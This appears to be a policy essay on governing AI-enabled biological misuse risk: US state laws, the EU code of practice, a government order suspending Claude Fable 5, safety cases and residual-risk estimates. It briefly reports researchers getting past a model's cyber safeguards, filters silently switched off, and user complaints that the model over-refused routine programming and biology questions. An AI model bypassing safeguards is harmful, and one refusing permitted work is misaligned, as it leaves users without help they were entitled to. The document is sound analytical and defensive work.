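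California cannot use SB 53 to stop a release. The law has no "kill switch" requirement and no fixed set of tests, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. It does give companies' promises some legal force. If OpenAI released a High model without the safeguards its own framework requires, the Attorney General could sue. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

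New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois now share the same core template.

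Illinois adds an outside audit to that template with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a first for such a law. In the version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents and forbids the developer to link payment to the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

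Only one rule in the Illinois act resembles a ban. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, but not whether its model is safe, so a company with a serious biological finding could file it and release the model the next day. A summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft confirms that the filing requirement is in the signed act. In the senate's version, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

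None of these penalties would worry a large company much, since a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Bad publicity and evidence for later lawsuits probably matter more. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorneys general can seek these penalties, though employees in California can sue if they face retaliation for reporting a danger. That right may be the most useful part of the law for an employee who thinks the company is hiding a finding.

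### Safeguards and withdrawal in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include biological weapons. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act gives little detail on how to comply, so independent experts wrote a code of practice. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

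The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets the developer decide whether the risk is acceptable but requires it to follow a set procedure. The developer defines measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and explains why it considers the risk acceptable.

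The developer must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. Suppose the developer's upper biological level begins at a test score of 60, the new model scores 55, and earlier tests underestimated similar models by up to 8 points. Its true score could be as high as 63, so the developer should not treat the model as safely below that level.

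If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must fix the problem before proceeding with development, internal use or release. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. The written requirement is close to the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, but a company that abandons the code remains subject to the Act.

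The code lets developers choose their safeguards. Its examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and giving access only to vetted users. It also encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities. A developer that blocks all biology content might therefore meet the safety requirement without doing everything the code encourages.

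The Commission doesn't approve models before release. It receives a report by the release date, or up to 15 working days later if the Commission considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The full report must compare the risks with and without safeguards, and include at least five random examples from each relevant test. It must also state the conditions under which the developer's argument would no longer hold, which gives the Commission something definite to check when a new trial or bypass appears.

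The EU's rules on stolen models are much stricter than California's. A theft must be reported even if nobody has been hurt. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model and its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. Models already on the EU market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

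The Commission would usually talk to the developer first, and it can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. This should produce more precise measures than a sudden ban, but it could take weeks or months. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's highest court.

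These powers are too new to judge by results. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology policy, thinks the code may shape what other countries expect of developers. The code's main weakness is that companies still write their own definitions of acceptable risk, and the Commission needs enough biologists and AI specialists to dispute those definitions.

### Government testers and the White House accord

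The US and UK governments each have a body that tests advanced models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK's technology department. Neither can legally block a release. Developers give them access by agreement, sometimes before launch, and decide what to do with the findings.

The two institutes can still influence a developer's decision. In 2025 Anthropic credited them with finding weaknesses in its safeguards, which it then fixed. They may also know more than a company about how real attackers work, because their governments have classified information about threats. But a company can decline to have a model tested, or release it before the testers have finished.

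*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 91% supported reporting incidents and sharing security information. Few governments had tried these measures, so the results are better evidence of what experts would support than of what works.

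On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory's auditor objected to the release of a model with dangerous biological abilities, the accord would give the government no legal means to stop the release.

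### How the US government took Fable 5 offline

Only one government order has so far taken a leading model offline worldwide, and it did not concern biology. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government directed it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees.

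The concern was a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the directive to Amazon researchers who used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. The account discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

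CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. An ordinary account doesn't show its owner's nationality, and US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

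On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for selected government organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the problem the Amazon researchers had found. Fable 5 became available again on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and on other companies' cloud platforms soon afterwards.

The government could impose the order within hours but took 18 days to lift it. That may be justified if a model is about to help someone start an epidemic, because officials can stop the danger first and investigate afterwards. It's much harder to justify for a narrow weakness in a filter. The speed depended on Anthropic hosting the models, since no order could have recovered published weights.

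The order was too broad for its purpose. The government was worried about one kind of cyberattack, but people also lost a tool for writing, programming and research. Anthropic said the model was available to hundreds of millions of people. A narrower filter eventually fixed the problem, and the government might have requested one at the start with a short deadline.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls, and the firm advises companies to assess whether they need controls on users' nationality. Checking every user's passport would be intrusive and slow. A developer that runs a vetted-access programme already knows its members' nationalities, so it could at least keep approved users connected while it dealt with a similar order.

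Nationality would also be a poor test for biological risk, because a citizen can misuse a model as easily as a foreigner. An order that suspended particular biological capabilities of the model for everyone except vetted users would reduce the danger more than one based on nationality, and would disrupt far less work.

The public still knows the government's reasons mainly through Anthropic, the company the government acted against. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials presented their evidence only verbally. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, an entry in a database of government measures, cites Anthropic's statement and labels it non-official. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and outsiders had little information from the government to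 compare with its account.

Some secrecy would be easier to defend in a biological case, but the government could still give the company the details in confidence and let independent experts with security clearance check them. It could also publish the legal basis, the kind of risk and the conditions for restoring access without revealing anything dangerous.

Within days of the models' return, some users complained that Fable 5 blocked more programming tasks and even basic biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine programming requests would go to a weaker model and promised to distinguish them better from misuse. A company whose product has just been shut down has good reason to make its filters too strict, even in subjects the order didn't cover.

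Anthropic warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This is probably true, since every developer's safeguards can be bypassed. But the argument is weaker for biology, because a single answer that removes a serious bottleneck in making a weapon could do lasting harm, whereas programmers can repair a software flaw once they know about it. Officials should therefore consider what a bypass lets people do, as well as whether one exists and how narrow it is.

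The company wants the authorities to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. The US government has since become more involved in releases, even though there is no such law. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to give the government a preview of the GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

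### Should governments test biological models before release?

The laws on general-purpose AI do not cover most specialized biology models. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model discussed earlier, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each letter, by a common rule of thumb, so this version needed roughly 2.2 × 10^24 calculations. That is about 2% of the computing threshold in the state laws and 22% of the EU's. Most university groups are also far below the $500 million revenue threshold.

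The United States briefly had a rule designed for such models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 calculations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers whose models exceeded it had to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests. The rule would have covered Evo 2, whose training used about 20 times as many calculations as the threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

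*AI and biosecurity* (2024), by Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, proposed mandatory evaluation of advanced biological models. The requirement would cover models trained with very large amounts of computing power or on especially sensitive biological data, but not most academic tools. The data criterion is important because a small model trained on sensitive data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on data from harmless organisms.

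The case for mandatory tests has grown stronger since then. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that researchers from several universities warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. The researchers argued that other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate this. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told the reporters that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. CAISI is an obvious candidate to conduct these reviews.

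Voluntary testing works worst for open-weight models, which make up much of this field, because nobody can recall them if a problem appears later. A legal requirement would also keep careful developers from falling behind competitors that skip the tests.

Opponents reasonably object that a university laboratory may have no money for a security evaluation and that a long queue could delay useful tools for months. They also point out that researchers could avoid the rule by training just below the threshold or publishing from another country. The tests are also immature. An agency that clears a model based on a weak test may give people false confidence, particularly if further training can restore missing abilities, as it did with Evo 2.

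Regulation could also favour large companies. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that they could influence the process until only a few models get through, and calls for stable standards that developers know in advance. Screening DNA orders, which many protein designers prefer, would avoid this problem, but a government that relied on it alone would have no second barrier.

A narrow requirement seems justified despite these objections. Suppose developers release 200 biological models a year and ten meet the criteria for computing power or sensitive data. If one government team needs three weeks to test each model, it could test all ten in 30 weeks, and the other 190 would require no extra work from their developers. The government should pay for the tests, which should use harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms and include a version of each model that testers have trained further.

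The agency would also need the power to delay a release. Otherwise developers could ignore the test results, and testing would be only another form of disclosure. To prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 order, the law should require the agency to give the developer its reasons in writing and allow an appeal to independent experts. The law should also set a deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which the developer may release the model unless the agency has found a specific danger.

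## Checking that a response is enough, and choosing between responses

A developer that has added safeguards to a dangerous model still has to decide whether the remaining, or residual, risk is low enough. A filter's test score doesn't settle this, because even if the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, the number of attacks it prevents depends on how many people try, how long they persist and what they could have done without the model. Someone has to judge what is sufficient under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model rated High.

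### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model isn't very capable, the developer can argue that it could not help an attacker much, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case. Once a model is found to pose serious biological risk, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to show that its safeguards make the system safe enough despite the model's abilities.

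Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through such an argument for an imaginary hosted assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The central claim is that, with safeguards in place, the expected harm from the assistant stays below a limit chosen beforehand. The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

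The developer first measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need, and expert testers try to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them. It then adds to their total the time they would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

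The estimate is conservative only if the testers are better at this than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to hire people with proven skill, pay them large sums for success and avoid anyone with a reason to fail, such as owning shares in the company.

The developer then converts the testers' time into expected harm. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards delay the attacker's progress:

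p<sub>with safeguards</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>without safeguards</sub>(r/Q)

An attacker who gets Q answers a day from an unprotected model needs r/Q days to get r answers. With safeguards, he needs E(r) extra days to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose a novice who gets five answers a day from the model has a 2% chance of success after 40 days, once he has 200 answers, and no chance before then. If safeguards meant that testers needed 60 extra days to get the same answers, he would reach 2% only on day 100. If half of all attackers would persist for 40 days but only a tenth for 100, the average chance of success falls from 1% to 0.2%. The developer then subtracts attackers' chance of success without any AI. If that is 0.1%, the safeguards have cut the model's contribution from 0.9 to 0.1 percentage points.

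The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below the limit, and keeps testing it because far more people can look for weaknesses after release. If the risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a month was fast enough. A month would be much too slow if someone could cause serious harm within days.

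Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of which come from expert judgement. It assumes attackers ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards. They acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause great harm, as is often true of skilled attackers. Its main value is that the developer must write down every claim the release depends on, so others can check each one.

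### What companies and outside testers have shown

The companies' own assessments are less exact. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty. Its August report covered the same dangers, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, notes that the report treated weapons less formally than misaligned models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI made these changes after the Hugging Face incident, and much of the announcement concerns AI agents escaping control rather than people misusing a model.

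One claim in the example by Clymer and colleagues is that the safeguards will stay in place. Anthropic made a similar claim that turned out to be false. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Testing the public version could not have revealed the problem, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged.

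Anthropic later had one of its models search the human side of the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, but reading only flagged transcripts gives little evidence about what the search missed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed.

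Outside reviewers can find errors that a company overlooks. METR, which had access to some confidential material, judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That review did not cover biology. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

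Before release, SecureBio tests models in a form as close as possible to the public version, and also asks for a version without safeguards. Outside testers have confirmed that leading models contain a great deal of dangerous biological knowledge and that safeguards make it harder to obtain, though skilled people still sometimes get past them. The testers have not confirmed any company's estimate of the remaining risk. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, and current evaluations largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

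GovAI also wants developers to assess each version they offer, because the same model may have different safeguards for different users. For example, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organizations in October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, but it refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%. A safety case for Astra would therefore provide little evidence about the safety of GPT-Rosalind-6, which depends much more on who can use it.

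### A simple estimate of residual risk

A developer can compare responses with a much simpler formula:

added events per year = A × b × (p1 − p0)

A is the number of people who try to carry out an attack each year, and b is the share of them who get the dangerous capability despite the safeguards. An attacker's chance of success is p0 without the model and p1 with it.

If 20 people try each year, all of them can use the capability (b = 1), and it raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the model adds 20 × 1 × 0.002 = 0.04 events a year, or one every 25 years. If safeguards stop nine in ten of these people from using the capability, b falls to 0.1 and the model adds 0.004 events a year, or one every 250 years.

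These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. A may be small. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, so most people who could attempt one evidently don't want to. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* summarizes a survey in which experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with more capable AI. That increase of 0.012 a year falls between the two results above, but it is based on opinions about a different kind of event.

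If each of the three factors could be three times too high or too low, the true result could be up to 27 times smaller or larger than the estimate. Comparisons between safeguards on the same model are more reliable, because a filter that cuts b from 1 to 0.1 removes 90% of the added risk whatever the other values are.

The formula also leaves out people who attempt an attack only because the model makes it seem possible. If A rises from 20 to 40 and b is 0.1, the model's help adds 40 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.008 events. The 20 extra people would add 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 events even without that help. In this example, most of the added risk comes from people the model motivated to try, and better filtering of technical answers would not reduce that part of the risk.

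A limit on how often events occur is meaningful only if the developer also considers how many people each event would kill. If each event kills 1,000 people, 0.004 events a year means four expected deaths a year. In a podcast, RAND (2026) discussed events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which had about seven million confirmed deaths. If each event killed 70 million people, the same rate would mean 280,000 expected deaths a year, which no developer could reasonably call acceptable.

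### Three worked choices

The three models below are hypothetical. The developer has set a limit of 0.005 added events a year for the first and third. Each event involving the second model would do ten times as much harm, so the limit for that model is 0.0005.

| Model | Response | b | p1 − p0 | Added events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted general model that helps novices (A = 20) | None | 1 | 0.2 points | 0.04 |
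| | Refusal training only | 0.5 | 0.2 points | 0.02 |
| | Filter and account monitoring | 0.1 | 0.2 points | 0.004 |
| | All biology for vetted users only | 0.02 | 0.2 points | 0.0008 |
| Hosted model that helps experts (A = 0.5) | Narrow filter | 0.5 | 2 points | 0.005 |
| | Broad public filter, with vetted access | 0.04 | 2 points | 0.0004 |
| | Broad filter for everyone | 0.03 | 2 points | 0.0003 |
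| Open-weight biology model (A = 10) | Release as trained | 1 | 0.1 points | 0.01 |
| | Release after filtering the training data | 1 | 0.02 points | 0.002 |
| | The same, after users train it further | 1 | 0.08 points | 0.008 |
| | Host it for registered users | 0.05 | 0.1 points | 0.0005 |

For the general model, a filter with account monitoring is the best choice. Restricting all biology to vetted users would be safer, but it would cut off students, patients and doctors to reduce a risk that is already below the limit. The margin is thin, though, and the filter is no longer enough if b rises above 0.125 or more than 25 people try each year. A widely shared way around the filter could easily have that effect, so the developer needs the continual testing that Clymer and colleagues describe and should be ready to restrict access quickly.

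The second model would help perhaps one skilled team every two years, but it would help that team a great deal. A narrow filter performs badly because such a team can ask questions that look like ordinary research. A broad filter for the public, combined with access for vetted users, only just meets the limit. Blocking everyone would be slightly safer, but vaccine researchers would also lose the model.

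This choice depends on very few malicious experts getting through the vetting or stealing the weights. If b were 0.2 instead of 0.04, the result would be 0.002, four times the limit. If false credentials were the cause, the developer should withdraw the vetted version. If theft was the cause, the developer should not keep or build such a model until it improves its security. The five working scientists whose accounts Anthropic banned in 2026 suggest that an optimistic value of b would be unwise.

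With the open-weight model, b stays at 1 after release, so the developer can reduce the risk only by making the model less useful to an attacker. Filtering the training data seems to achieve this, since the first estimate is 0.002. But if users can restore most of the missing ability, as researchers partly did with Evo 2, the estimate rises to 0.008. The developer should therefore host the model for registered users, even though other scientists will find it harder to check and extend the work.

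Evidence that the filtering lasts would reverse this choice. If skilled testers could not raise the added chance of success above 0.05 percentage points by training the model further, releasing the weights would meet the limit and preserve the benefits of open research. Hosting the model would still make it easier for the developer to correct a mistake.

### When a rival has released an equally able model

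OpenAI's and Google's policies both allow a developer to consider a rival's less protected model. In the formula, the rival's release raises p0. If anyone can download an unprotected model that gives them a 0.3% chance of success, a second model of the same ability adds 20 × 1 × (0.3% − 0.3%) = 0 events. Safeguards on the second model would then inconvenience scientists without preventing any events.

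This works only if attackers can use the rival's model. Suppose that model is hosted and its safeguards stop nine in ten attackers, so it adds 0.004 events a year. If the second developer then drops its own safeguards, everyone gets the capability and the total rises to 0.04 events a year. The second developer would be responsible for the increase of 0.036, even though its model is no more capable than its rival's.

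The combined risk can also be too large even when each company meets its own limit. If five companies had models like this, each with safeguards that stop nine in ten attackers, an attacker who tried all five would have a 41% chance of getting past at least one, assuming his chances are independent. The combined result would be about 0.016 events a year, more than three times the limit for one company. Anthropic's risk reports therefore assess both the risk its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Other companies should do the same, because a developer can make its added risk look small by pointing to its competitors.

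A rival model's equal score on a general biology test is not enough to justify relaxing safeguards either. The developer should have experts check whether the rival's model gives equally good help at the step where attackers usually fail. It should also consider whether the rival might fix or withdraw its model, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June 2026. If that happens after the developer has relaxed its safeguards, the developer's model becomes the easiest to misuse.

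A developer may reasonably stop blocking questions that an open-weight model already answers correctly. It should keep filtering anything its own model does better, and continue to monitor the questions it no longer blocks. A person who asks a long series of worrying questions is still worth investigating, even if each answer is available elsewhere.

### Defences outside the model

No developer alone can reduce every term in the formula. Filters and vetting reduce b, but other organizations have more influence over how many people try, whether they succeed and how much damage they do.

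Screening synthetic DNA orders is the most important outside defence against an attacker who needs to buy genetic material. It reduces the chance of success with or without AI, while a model's own filter cannot prevent attacks that don't involve the model. If screening halved both p0 and p1 in the first example, the expected number of attacks would fall from 0.06 to 0.03 a year with an unprotected model, and from 0.02 to 0.01 without any model.

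Screening is weaker against newly designed organisms. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the best AI systems at the time were well short of being able to design such organisms easily. Scientists have since used AI to design entirely new viruses, according to the RAND podcast, though these infect only bacteria. A developer whose model helps with biological design should therefore not assume that screening will catch what its safeguards miss.

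In August 2026 RAND (2026) published a strategy with nine measures meant to compensate for one another's weaknesses. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through safeguards for open models and managed-access programmes. One expands screening of customers and of materials that someone could use to make a weapon. Three are meant to deter attacks by providing early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding rapidly to outbreaks. The last two are real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and sharing of warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

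RAND matches the defences to the attacker. Restricting access to materials or information may stop a person with little money or expertise. A state can get these in other ways, so for states RAND puts more weight on making an attack seem costly, likely to fail or likely to be traced. In the formula, deterrence reduces A, while a fast outbreak response reduces the damage from each event.

Sharing information matters because an attacker may leave small traces in several places. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* quotes RAND's finding that signals that seem ambiguous on their own can form a recognizable pattern together. An AI company might see a few odd questions and a DNA company an unusual order, but neither would have much reason to act on what it saw. Pooling these records would help, but it would also expose confidential research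 and put innocent scientists under suspicion, so it needs strict rules on who may search them.

RAND's strategy would also make science less open, which could slow down the research it is meant to protect. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens in an interview reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the biological data most vulnerable to misuse, which now circulates freely, should be available through tiers of access.

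The case for several layers of defence is strong, but RAND's nine measures are still a plan, and some will take years to build. Several also lose their effect if the United States acts alone. A developer deciding today should count only the defences that already work. If the developer assumes in its safety case that DNA companies will stop half of all attackers, it needs evidence that the companies that attackers would use screen their orders.

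### When to tighten or loosen the response

A developer should decide in advance which events will make it reconsider. GovAI recommends that companies state how their safeguards will become stronger as a model's uplift grows, even if the model stays within the same capability level. The following signs call for a stricter response:

- Testers get past the safeguards in much less time than the safety case assumes, or an effective technique becomes public.
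- A new trial finds greater uplift, especially among people with some training.
- The developer connects the model to new tools or data that help with a step where attackers usually fail.
- Monitoring finds more serious attempts at misuse, or attempts by more skilled people.
- Someone steals the weights or an exempt account, or the developer discovers that a safeguard was switched off.
- Repairs take longer than the time the developer expects to have before the risk passes its limit.

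The response should address the part of the risk estimate that has changed. If a filter fails, the developer can repair it or temporarily send biology questions to a weaker model. If a trial shows that skilled teams gain much more from the model than expected, a better filter may not be enough, and the developer may have to limit access to vetted users or withdraw the model.

Other signs permit a looser response:

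- A large enough trial with current models and trained participants finds little uplift.
- A more precise filter blocks fewer harmless requests and, in the same tests as before, misses no more dangerous ones.
- Vetted users have worked under supervision for long enough to show what normal use looks like, and testers posing as malicious applicants have failed to get in.
- Outside defences have improved, and independent tests confirm it.
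- An open-weight model gives the same help with the specific questions the developer wants to unblock.

This list should not include a year without an attack or complaints from scientists, though complaints are a good reason to look for a more precise filter.

The developer should tighten safeguards in response to early evidence and loosen them only after repeating the tests that justified them. It should also loosen one safeguard at a time, starting with a small group of users. If it loosened the filter and the account checks together and misuse then increased, it would not know which change to reverse.
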